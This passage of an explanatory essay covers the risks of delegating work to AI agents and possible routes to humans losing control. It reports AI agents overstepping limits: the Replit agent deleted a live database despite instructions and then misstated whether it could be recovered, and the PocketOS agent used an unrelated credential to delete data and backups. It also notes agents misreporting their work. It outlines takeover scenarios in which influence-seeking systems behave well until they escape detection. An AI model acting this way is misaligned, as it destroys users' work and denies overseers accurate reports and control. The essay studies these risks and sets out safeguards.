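The health-risk tool is the only clear case of a machine learning system that reliably optimized for something other than what its users wanted, though its target was partly right because the hospitals also hoped to reduce costs. The flash crash program is closer to misalignment than it first seems, because it met a target that left out the price. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes this kind of incomplete goal, although the program did not use machine learning. Korinek and Balwit would presumably classify the petrol pricing systems as directly aligned but socially misaligned.

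The four ways faults grow don't require a clever or misaligned system, and better alignment would not have prevented Knight's losses. The cases are weaker evidence about systems that might conceal a fault. Knight's software sent out 97 emails that pointed to the problem, and the hospital's data showed the bias as soon as somebody compared scores with illness. An agent that misreports its own work, as some models did in the business simulations, would remove such clues, and the fault would take longer to find.

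### Incidents with AI agents

The best-known incident with a deployed agent ended within days. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from the programming company Replit. Although he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, it deleted the application's live database, including records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a program could not reach real data.

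The agent broke an explicit instruction and gave false information about the result, which looks worse than incompetence. But it may have been mistaken about the backup rather than deceptive, and one incident cannot show whether a system reliably pursues the wrong goal. To find out, Replit would have to put the agent in the same situation many times, as UK AISI's researchers did with Mythos 5.

In the same month, Google's Gemini CLI, a programming agent, lost a user's files by mistake while trying to move them into a new folder. It had failed to create the folder but did not check, so its move commands overwrote the files one after another. Its misunderstanding of the computer's state is enough to explain the loss, whereas the Replit agent could have done its damage out of haste or a mistaken goal.

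At larger companies, people often dispute who is to blame. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Amazon's Kiro agent had contributed to a 13-hour interruption at the company's cloud business the previous December, after the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed human error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than intended, and said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in part of China. Both accounts can be true, because an engineer who gives an agent too much access has made a mistake, and the agent's choice determines how much harm the mistake does.

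In April 2026, PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, was using the programming tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent ran into a problem with a password, found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the firm's live data and the backups stored with it. The deletion took nine seconds. Until the hosting company recovered the data, rental companies had no record of bookings for customers who arrived to collect cars.

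The harm in these cases was small compared with the billions involved in Robodebt, and Lemkin's database, Amazon's service and PocketOS's data were all restored. The attacks on outsiders in UK AISI's security tests and the breach of Hugging Face were a more alarming kind of harm. People have also used agents for deliberate attacks. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broken into a few. That was misuse, since the agent was serving the people instructing it.

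### What incident databases leave out

Several organisations collect cases like these. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, relies mostly on news stories and reports that people send in, while the OECD runs a monitor that searches the news automatically. Both are useful for finding out what can go wrong, but much less so for finding out how often it does, because they count failures but not successes. Fifty deleted databases would be a terrible record for a thousand agents but a very good one for a hundred million. A rising count may also mean only that more people use agents, or that journalists have become more interested in them.

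The incident databases also probably miss some kinds of harm more than others. When a system deletes a company's data, the loss has a clear date and victim, and someone usually complains about it on social media. A patient whom the health-risk tool passed over couldn't know that a different proxy would have put them on the list, and drivers who paid slightly more for petrol had no incident to report. Fast faults are therefore probably over-represented, while faults that spread by copying, delay or interaction tend to appear only if someone investigates. A company that finds such a fault in its own records may prefer to fix it quietly.

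Telling misalignment from error requires the agent's instructions, its record of actions and preferably repeated runs, but even detailed news stories seldom include these. If the retailer's purchasing agent favoured the wrong suppliers for a year, the first public sign might be a pottery closing down, and the people who compile AI incident databases would have no reason to list it.

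## Could people lose the ability to take the work back?

Finding a fault in a delegated system is of little use if nobody else can do the job. Klarna could bring people back into customer service in 2025 because many people still knew how to handle complaints. The kitchenware retailer could rehire its refund clerks just as easily this year. Rehiring may be harder in fifteen years if the clerks have retired, the younger staff have never decided a refund, and customers expect an answer in ten seconds.

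There is some evidence that individuals lose skills when they rely on AI, and a little evidence about whether whole professions will. The larger claim, that people could lose control of an economy or a government, is supported mostly by argument.

### Out of practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who run industrial plants and fly aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Even a motivated person cannot pay close attention for much more than half an hour to a display where little happens. Taking over is even harder, because it calls for skills the operator no longer practises, at a moment when something unusual has gone wrong.

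Bainbridge also noticed that operators of her day coped partly because they had learned to do the job by hand, and that their successors would not have learned this. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because people would rarely have to step in.

In a well-known example, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in June 2009, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew put the aircraft into a stall and never recovered from it, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators recommended, among other things, that pilots get more practice flying by hand at high altitude.

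Keeping clerks in practice costs money, though not always much. If the retailer had its clerks decide a tenth of refunds themselves, at $6.00 a case instead of the agent's $0.30, it would spend an extra $1,710 a week. A manager who bought the agent to save on wages might still cut this expense first, because the agent could handle the same refunds for less.

The best-known recent evidence comes from doctors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers 19 experienced specialists at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI, or about 60 fewer per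 1,000 patients.

In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, which is also below the original 28.4%. Either they had lost so much skill after a few months of help that AI could not make up for it, or something else had changed too, such as the mix of patients or the workload. The study was observational, so it cannot show which explanation is right. A better test would have the same doctors work without AI for a few months and see whether their detection rate recovered. If it did, the doctors would have lost skill but could regain it easily.

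### The missing juniors

Catalini, Hui and Wu are more worried about people who never learn the job. They give two reasons why the experience needed to check agents' work could run out. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, which agents often take over first. And when senior staff correct an agent, their corrections can become training data that helps a developer automate the senior jobs too. A single firm has little reason to prevent this, since a buyer it trains for five years can leave for a competitor.

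A hypothetical example shows why people might be late to notice that they are losing the ability to do the work. Suppose retailers employ 1,000 experienced buyers. Each year 40 retire, and 40 juniors who have finished five years of training replace them. Then the retailers stop hiring juniors.

| Years after hiring stops | Experienced buyers left |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 800 |
| 15 | 600 |

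For five years nothing seems wrong, because the juniors already in training keep qualifying as buyers. If the retailers become worried in year 10 and start hiring again, the first new buyers will be ready in year 15, when the shortage will have doubled. The remaining buyers can also charge more for their time, which makes every check more expensive.

Data from 2026 are mixed on whether this has begun. In the United States, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but could not detect a fall in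 total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reported that youth hiring in Canada had also dropped in jobs with little exposure.

The American and French figures are what we would expect early on if Catalini and colleagues were right, but the Canadian figures suggest that a weak market for young workers could produce much the same pattern without AI. None of the three measures training directly. A firm could hire half as many juniors and teach them better, or hire as many as before and have them paste an agent's answers into a form. Testing the argument would require following new recruits for several years and measuring how well they catch an agent's mistakes.

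### Asking a chatbot what to do

To take work back, people also need their own view of what is happening and what they want. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, for signs that people were losing this. The paper counted a conversation as potentially disempowering if it could leave the user with false beliefs, if the user handed moral judgements to the AI, or if the user had it make decisions that depend on personal values. In severe cases, Claude confirmed people's belief that intelligence services were persecuting them, or wrote all of a user's messages in a romance, specifying the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending.

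Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software, the largest group of conversations.

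They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message because "it wasn't me". They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not go back and say so. The ratings are also approximate because another Claude model made them. In tests, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels.

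Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to the average conversation. A company that trains its assistant to earn approval could therefore make such conversations slightly more common without meaning to. They did become more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, and one possibility is that different people were giving feedback.

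On one view, losing a skill is not disempowering in itself. Someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars can still get where they want to go. That seems right as long as the satellites work, but anyone who wants to take a task back from an AI system has to be able to do it without that system.

These are private conversations, so they provide little evidence about firms. Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection: teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' output reflects their human members' values less well. Important work could then drift away from what people want while people were still nominally doing it.

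### Four accounts of a catastrophe

Several writers have tried to explain how dependence on AI could end in permanent disempowerment. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described two routes in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, added the "production web" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Jan Kulveit and colleagues described "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. They disagree about how much of the danger comes from misaligned systems and how much from competition.

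| Account | What goes wrong | Does it need misaligned systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable goals (Christiano) | Systems become very good at raising figures that only stand in for what people want | Yes, but pursuing a proxy is enough |
| Influence-seeking (Christiano) | Systems behave well until they no longer need to, then fail together | Yes, and they must escape detection |
| Production web (Critch) | Automated firms end up serving one another | Disputed |
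| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Institutions stop needing people and so stop serving them | No, competition is enough |

### Getting what can be measured

Christiano's slow scenario starts from the difference between goals that people can measure and goals that they can't. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Nobody can use trial and error in this way to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because the answer comes too late and is too hard to measure. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap in how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal.

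At first, companies raise profits by giving customers what they want, and police forces reduce reported crime by preventing crime. Later it becomes easier to raise profits by manipulating customers, and to improve the crime figures by discouraging complaints. People notice and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for anyone to repair by reasoning about it, so people give the repairs to AI systems, which also learn by trial and error and also pursue something measurable. This resembles the refunds agent, whose speed and true value rose together until speed reached 5, but here nobody can work out at what point the measure and the true value stop rising together.

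Christiano does not expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and there would be reasonable arguments that AI systems were no worse than the shareholders and officials they had replaced. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. It would also look poor, and looking prosperous is one of the easiest goals to measure.

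### Failing together

The fast scenario adds systems that seek influence, either for its own sake or as a means to something else, as in the argument about power-seeking. Such a system would score well in training, because doing what the trainers reward is a good way to gain influence. Christiano does not know how often training would produce one. Developers improve their models gradually, so they might instil roughly the right goals before a model is capable enough to benefit from pretending to have them. But he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default, and thinks it possible, though less likely, that they would appear nearly every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

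The scenario then runs as follows:

1. Influence-seeking systems make themselves useful, for example by earning money for their owners or giving sensible policy advice, so people trust them with more.
2. A few fail visibly. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. People fix these cases, and the better they do so, the fewer medium-sized warnings they get.
3. Society comes to depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once.
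4. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes some systems to fail. Their failures put others in unfamiliar conditions, and those fail too.
5. Influence-seeking systems now have more to gain from controlling what comes next than from cooperating, and people cannot get rid of them.

The third step depends on how alike the systems are. Suppose five wholesalers supply a city with food, and each uses an agent that breaks down in one week out of 50. If the breakdowns are independent, all five agents will break down in the same week about once in six million years. If all five wholesalers rent the same model and the same trigger disables it, the agents will all break down together about once a year. This can happen without any bad intentions, but influence-seeking systems would be more dangerous because they could behave perfectly until a failure would be unrecoverable. A long record of good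 weeks would therefore be very weak evidence that they were safe.

People could also lose control without any open disaster. As governments and armies automate, control depends on a complicated system, and one day a general might give an order and find that nothing happens. Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, thought Christiano's gentle wording hid the importance of force. People who still had an army could take a power station back from the AI systems running it. In the fast scenario they can't, because by then any army that matters is automated as well. Christiano agreed that this was an important part of the scenario.

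### Could half-aligned systems repair alignment?

Another difficulty, which Shulman raised, is that systems this capable would also be very capable researchers, and people would surely put them to work on alignment. They would not have to be perfectly aligned to help, only aligned well enough to produce work that people could check and use.

AI systems already help with safety work on a small scale. Anthropic, for example, had Claude search millions of transcripts for attacks on outsiders. Half-aligned systems would be especially helpful in the slow scenario, where they hide nothing and pursue whatever people measure. If researchers can measure progress on alignment, they could use the same trial and error that caused the problem to help fix it.

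Christiano's essay offers a partial reply to Shulman. It compares attempts to suppress influence-seeking to an immune system, which works only if it understands the threat better than the threat understands it. Once AI systems outthink people, the suppression has to be automated too, and then it comes under the same pressure. Rewarding systems that seem straightforward would make seeming straightforward the best way to gain influence. The answer to Shulman therefore depends on how much of alignment research people can check. They can easily verify a proof or a caught attack, but not a judgement that a new model is safe to put in charge of a power grid. METR's staff had models design evaluations for them and found none of these useful. Repairs also have to keep up with deployment.

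### Firms that serve one another

Critch's story has no villain, and it begins with a product that most companies would happily buy:

1. Software firms sell a management assistant that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their departments, and companies that do not use it fall behind.
2. Largely automated firms in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing trade mostly with one another, because they close deals faster than firms with human staff. Together they can keep going without anyone outside the web.
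3. They replace their remaining workers, with generous pensions, and sell people excellent goods at very low prices.
4. The firms switch to their own digital currencies because banks are too slow. Regulators lose the paper trail, and courts struggle to find any harm to consumers in ever cheaper goods.
5. People realise that the firms' goals do not include human survival. By then the factories are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs, so nobody can shut them down.
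6. The firms use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

Christiano, among others, has objected that aligned assistants would warn their owners. A shareholder could ask, "Will this company's plans leave my grandchildren enough water?" An assistant that was trying to help would answer honestly and would probably bring it up without being asked. If no assistant in the world does so, the assistants are misaligned, and the production web is a story about misalignment after all. Critch's own description supports this reading, because nobody chose the firms' true objectives, which are opaque results of training for productivity.

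Critch argues that the danger lies in the process rather than in any one firm. If one company's owners listen to a warning and stop, others take over its contracts and the web of companies keeps operating. Like Katja Grace's client, who fears what AI lawyers are doing to humanity but hires one anyway, a warned owner knows about the danger but can't stop it alone.

But good assistants could provide some of the means to coordinate. The two kitchenware retailers could not keep an agreement to check their agents' work because neither could see whether the other had stopped checking. An assistant they both trusted could monitor this, and other assistants could help voters and legislators draft a law that binds everyone. So if systems are aligned well enough to warn people, Critch's story depends on people failing to coordinate for decades despite clear warnings. That is possible, since it has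 happened with climate change, but people would have to ignore advisers much more persuasive than any they have had.

Assistants may not give such warnings. In Li and colleagues' tests, most of the models that broke the rules could identify their actions as unethical afterwards, but they had still taken them. An assistant that has learned to please its users, as in Sharma and colleagues' data, may also leave out bad news about those users' investments.

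### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and buy things, and partly because economies, states and cultures have always needed people to function. Because of that need, they could not treat people too badly for long. AI could remove the need in all three.

People have economic influence because firms need workers and customers. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink as a share of income, and firms gain more by selling to other automated firms than to people. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so a government that gives an outrageous order risks strikes and mutinies. If it can tax automated companies and rely on automated police, it risks much less. Culture needs people to create it and pass it on, so ideas that badly harm the people who hold them have tended to die out. AI systems that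 write most of what people read, and keep many of them company, could spread such ideas without needing people to pass them on.

Each institution can also weaken the others. Voters can now regulate an industry that mistreats them, but rich automated firms could lobby the state and fund the media that voters rely on. If taxes on workers' wages and spending provide 80% of a government's revenue, a general strike is a serious threat. If automated firms later provide 90%, the same strike endangers at most 10%, even though workers still have the right to strike.

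Every AI system in this account could do exactly what its owner asks. The retailer's owners might like their clerks and still replace them because a competitor has. The account also doesn't need a sudden jump in ability, so there may be no obvious moment to resist. This is its main difference from most arguments about AI catastrophe.

Tom Davidson replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He takes the pressures seriously but doubts that they would disempower humanity as a whole if AI systems were aligned, because systems that obey their owners would leave those owners in charge. Most people might lose influence to other people, such as the owners of AI companies or a government that no longer needed its citizens. That could be terrible, but it calls for different remedies, such as spreading ownership and preventing coups.

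Kulveit and colleagues' argument is usually compared to the case of states that live on oil revenue, which have often been less accountable to their citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found its oil and has remained one. Citizens elsewhere could likewise act while they still have power, by taxing automated firms and writing their own share of the proceeds into law. Norway's government still depends on Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, though, so its example doesn't show that rights survive when people have no leverage at all. An early settlement would be much easier to reach if the normal-technology view is right and institutions have time to adapt.

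Owners may also have less control than they appear to. In Christiano's slow scenario, investors own increasingly profitable companies and believe they are influencing how the money is used, but the advisers who manipulate them actually decide. Similarly, a shareholder who cannot follow the decisions of the retailer's agents can vote but has little idea how to vote well. This argument depends on misalignment, since an honest adviser would explain the decisions. Competition alone could take power from most people, as Kulveit and colleagues claim. For everyone to lose power, it seems the systems would also have to mislead the few people who still own them, or those owners would have to be unable to coordinate for a very long time.

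### What specialists expect

No one can observe how often societies lose control to AI, so estimates come from asking people. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. In this Delphi study, participants saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons after each round and could revise their own. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030.

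One of the 24 risks was loss of human agency and autonomy. It covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI making decisions that reduce human control, to the point where people might feel disempowered or become "cognitively enfeebled". Of the 272 experts, 127 considered themselves knowledgeable about this risk. It was not among the five risks they judged most severe.

The experts considered one future in which nobody adds new safeguards and another in which governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts. With those efforts, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for only five, of which loss of agency was not one. Its probability was therefore somewhere between 5% and 10%. Some related risks came out as follows:

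| Risk | Probability of catastrophe by 2030, with practical safeguards |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 11% |
| AI misalignment | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 7% |
| Loss of human agency | Between 5% and 10% |

The ranking fits Davidson's view fairly well, since experts thought catastrophe was more likely to result from a few people gaining too much power than from a general loss of agency. But different groups of experts rated the two risks, and the categories overlap. For example, one participant imagined people handing so many decisions to tools from two companies that the influence passed to the companies' owners.

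The experts' comments gave varied reasons. One expert, who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% without new safeguards and 5% with them, thought cheap measures would do little about gradual disempowerment. Another expected millions of interacting agents to become so essential that people could not "just turn it off" to find out what was wrong, and thought the risk would be neglected during the five years when people could do most about it.

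In these estimates, a catastrophe means more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Losing $100 billion would be dreadful but not permanent, so 5% to 10% is not the probability that people lose control for good. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than others, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than people with a good forecasting record do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these are for a disaster that kills at least 800 million people.

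The five-year deadline makes it less likely that people will lose the ability to take the work back in time to matter here. Five years is long enough for a cyberattack but short for most of the routes that Christiano, Critch and Kulveit describe. If retailers had stopped hiring junior buyers in 2025, the invented trade would still have all 1,000 of its experts in 2030.

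## What could keep delegation within safe limits?

People often delegate decisions to others whose interests differ from their own. Investors use financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and patients rely on doctors who spend less time on them than they would like. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when it makes sense to delegate to an imperfectly aligned AI system. In its analysis, this depends on the system's accuracy (how well its beliefs match the world), its alignment (how closely its goals match the user's) and its reach (the options open to it, which may differ from the user's).

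### When is an imperfect agent good enough?

In one example, Alice can open a box or leave it shut. The box is equally likely to hold a loss of $400 or a gain of $25, $100 or $225. Opening it loses $12.50 on average, so she leaves it shut and gets nothing. Bob can first look into a different box, which rules out one of the four amounts. But he judges each amount by its square root, so the $400 loss counts as 20 and the $225 gain as 15. Relative to the gains, the loss looks smaller to him than it does to Alice.

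| Who decides | Alice's average result |
|---|---|
| Alice | $0 |
| Bob | $22.92 |
| Bob, if he shared Alice's values | $29.17 |

Bob's misalignment costs Alice $6.25 a box, but his information is worth much more than that, so she should let him decide. The paper still recommends delegating when Alice also pays Bob a $50 fee, but by its own figures she would then lose about $27 a box. In another example, Bob's preferences differ from Alice's by a random amount. Her average payoff is 1.92 if he decides and 2.00 if she does, so she should keep the decision.

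Two people who think alike and want the same things can still get different results if one has greater reach, meaning access to more options. In a third example, Alice can open any of three boxes, while Bob can also open two more that always contain a reward. She averages 0.67 a box and he averages 1.90. Greater reach can just as easily do harm if it gives a misaligned agent access to much worse options.

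The condition for letting an agent make every decision is far more demanding. Herrmann and colleagues prove that Alice should delegate every decision to Bob only if, after learning all of his beliefs and preferences, she would find no two options that he ranks the wrong way round. If there were such a pair, she might face a choice between only those two, and she would do better to make it herself. Bob's good decisions elsewhere cannot make up for this, because the condition applies to each decision separately. Even if Bob shared her values, she would have to trust his forecasts completely. For example, whenever she learned that he expected a deal to earn at least $100, she would have to expect at least that much too.

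If Alice delegates only one kind of decision, most of the possible disagreements never come up. Suppose she faces only bets on rain and thinks the chance is 50%. Bob always forecasts 60% or 40%, but he is so underconfident that it always rains when he says 60% and never when he says 40%. Whatever the price of a bet, Alice does at least as well by letting Bob decide, and at some prices she does better. She would still disagree with him about some bets. When he says 60%, he would refuse to pay 90 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, but Alice, knowing that his 60% means certain rain, would buy it.

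The kitchenware retailer could apply this to its purchasing agent. Say the agent's better forecasts save $40,000 a season on routine reorders, and its slight preference for the wrong suppliers costs $10,000. The retailer should then delegate reorders. On new product lines, the agent's forecasts are barely better than a buyer's and save $5,000, while the same preference affects bigger contracts and costs $30,000. Buyers should keep handling those purchases, even though the agent is no more misaligned there than on reorders.

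Few firms have numbers like these. Herrmann and colleagues suggest learning them by trial, delegating some decisions and comparing the results, but concede that this works less well as the stakes rise. The retailer could learn a lot from 3,000 refunds a week and very little from forty large stock orders a year. The framework also covers only the principal's gains and losses, so a retailer could follow it perfectly and still delegate to an agent that leaves small potteries with unsold stock.

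A firm that rents an AI agent can do little about the agent's accuracy or alignment, but it can decide what the agent is allowed to do and whether a person reviews its actions before it takes them.

### Approval by people who are tired

Human approval helps only if the person would sometimes say no. People tend to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they have evidence against them, which is called automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 2023 by giving 27 radiologists mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

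The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that this bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so better design might reduce it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a related problem called anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The retailer could therefore have clerks decide a few cases before they see the agent's answer.

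The number of approval requests matters as well. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks its reviewer about five actions a day with one that asks about five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second system's reviewer is likely to approve a dangerous one without reading it, even though that system looks more cautious. The paper concludes that designers should treat human attention as a limited budget.

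*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving AI agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, typically showing a command but not its effect on the user's files. These reports cannot show how often approval prevents damage, because a user who refuses a harmful command has no damage to report. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have each named approval fatigue as a core weakness.

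The refund figures in an earlier calculation were based on the assumption that a person who checks a case never misses a bad one. If checkers do miss some, checking can cost more than it saves. A check costs $4.00, and the errors it could prevent cost society an average of $5.80 per case. Even for society as a whole, checking every case is worthwhile only if checkers catch at least 69% of the bad ones. If tired clerks caught only half, the total cost would be $7.20 a case, compared with $6.10 with no checks.

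Checking fewer cases more carefully could catch more of the bad ones. Suppose a retailer's clerk must approve all 3,000 weekly refunds, six of which are bad. The clerk has 48 seconds for each and might catch two of the six. If simple rules instead select the 300 riskiest refunds, the clerk has eight minutes for each. If those 300 include five of the bad cases and the clerk spots bad cases nine times out of ten, the clerk will stop four or five a week. The retailer could test this by planting known bad cases, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine.

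Reviewers also need more choices than approving or rejecting an action. The *Singapore Consensus* describes systems that let people review a plan before the agent starts, change a proposed action or redirect the agent halfway through. Tomašev and colleagues would let routine work pass without interruption but require people to give reasons for approving anything uncertain. They also warn against a "moral crumple zone", in which a person has no real control and mainly takes the blame. The retailer's clerk, who has 48 seconds per case, would be in that position if managers blamed the clerk for each missed complaint.

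Human approval can exist mainly on paper under European law too. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including tools for hiring and credit scoring. Developers must build these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them safely, with a stop button or something similar (European Commission, *Article 14*). The people in charge must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily protect anyone from it, and the article sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. Its strictest rule applies to some systems that identify people from a distance and requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control.

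None of these duties applies yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that a law postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of them were due to begin. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

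Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has only given itself more time. She thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, so stricter oversight after the delay would not satisfy her. The dispute does not affect the kitchenware retailer, because refunds, ordinary pricing and stock orders are not on the Act's high-risk list.

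### Limits that do not depend on attention

Under the computer security principle of least privilege, each user or program gets only the access its task requires. If an AI agent cannot place large orders, preventing a bad one does not depend on someone noticing it. Nobody has to work out whether the agent is misaligned, incompetent or hijacked by an outsider, because the limit works in all three cases.

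If the retailer's purchasing agent can spend at most $2,000 per order and $10,000 per week, and a buyer checks the stock every four weeks, the agent can waste at most $40,000 between checks. Without those limits, one mistaken order for 8,000 casserole dishes at $16 each would commit the retailer to paying $128,000. A limit only works if it can stop an order, which Knight Capital's $2 million limit could not do.

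Tomašev and colleagues propose matching an agent's permissions to the stakes and to how easily people can undo its actions. An agent could have standing permission for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, it would get access only when needed and only until the task ended, with a person's approval where appropriate. An agent that delegated part of its work could pass on only the permissions that part required. If an agent's record suddenly worsened, the system would withdraw its access automatically. When a reversible task fails, another agent can try again, but failure in an important, irreversible task should stop the work or bring in a person.

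*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026), gives similar advice. It says that the people who design or run the system should decide when the agent needs approval, and never leave that decision to the agent. It also says that agents should have no power to alter the logs of their actions, and that firms should start with a narrow set of actions, extend it as evidence comes in, and be ready to take powers away.

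Two of its invented scenarios could easily happen at the retailer. In one, a firm gives its purchasing agent broad access to payments, email and contracts for convenience, and reviews that access only at the start. An attacker who breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent can then do anything the agent can, and the records look normal because every action came from the agent's own account. In the other, an attacker takes over a third-party scheduling tool connected to the firm's customer support agent, then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds because the firm did not properly separate the agents.

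Reversibility matters to outsiders because an AI assistant's actions can harm people who had no say in how much power it had. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which an assistant was supposed to book gym classes for its user. It booked classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved. The harm was tiny, but the assistant could not undo the removal.

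Neither Tomašev and colleagues nor the agencies report testing how much these limits reduce harm from AI agents. Accidents provide better evidence. Jason Lemkin's Replit agent could not have deleted live data if it had only had access to a test copy, and Replit later separated test data from live data. At PocketOS, a narrower credential and separate backups would almost certainly have reduced the damage.

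Spending limits do little about small, frequent harms. They would not stop an agent from closing a complaint about a dangerous pressure cooker, because closing it spends nothing. The limits also cost money, because each refused permission delays some useful work, and managers who want the savings will be tempted to relax them. The agencies give the strictest advice, which is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and should put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. A firm that followed this advice strictly would give up delegating much of its most valuable work.

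### AI systems that check AI systems

A second AI system can read every case without getting tired, and it costs much less than a clerk. The Australian guidance recommends having such a system check new tasks against the firm's policy before the agent starts. It suggests approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and a person's approval as well for those with high stakes.

Suppose a checker costs the retailer $0.10 a case and catches 80% of the bad ones. The firm's cost falls from $1.10 a case with no checks to $0.56, and society's falls from $6.10 to $1.56. The firm gains even if it counts only its own losses, so it would have reason to use the checker without regulation. But if the checker catches only 10%, the firm's cost rises slightly, to $1.12, and society's falls only to $5.62. The checker's 3,000 approvals a week would also reassure the firm, even though it missed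 90% of the bad cases.

The catch rate depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Two checkers that each miss 20% of bad cases would together miss only 4% if their errors were independent, but the second adds nothing if both miss the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even if they came from different companies. Using a rival company's model as the checker may therefore help less than a buyer would expect. Tomašev and colleagues warn of this problem on a larger scale, where an economy that relies on a few underlying models could have a single point of failure.

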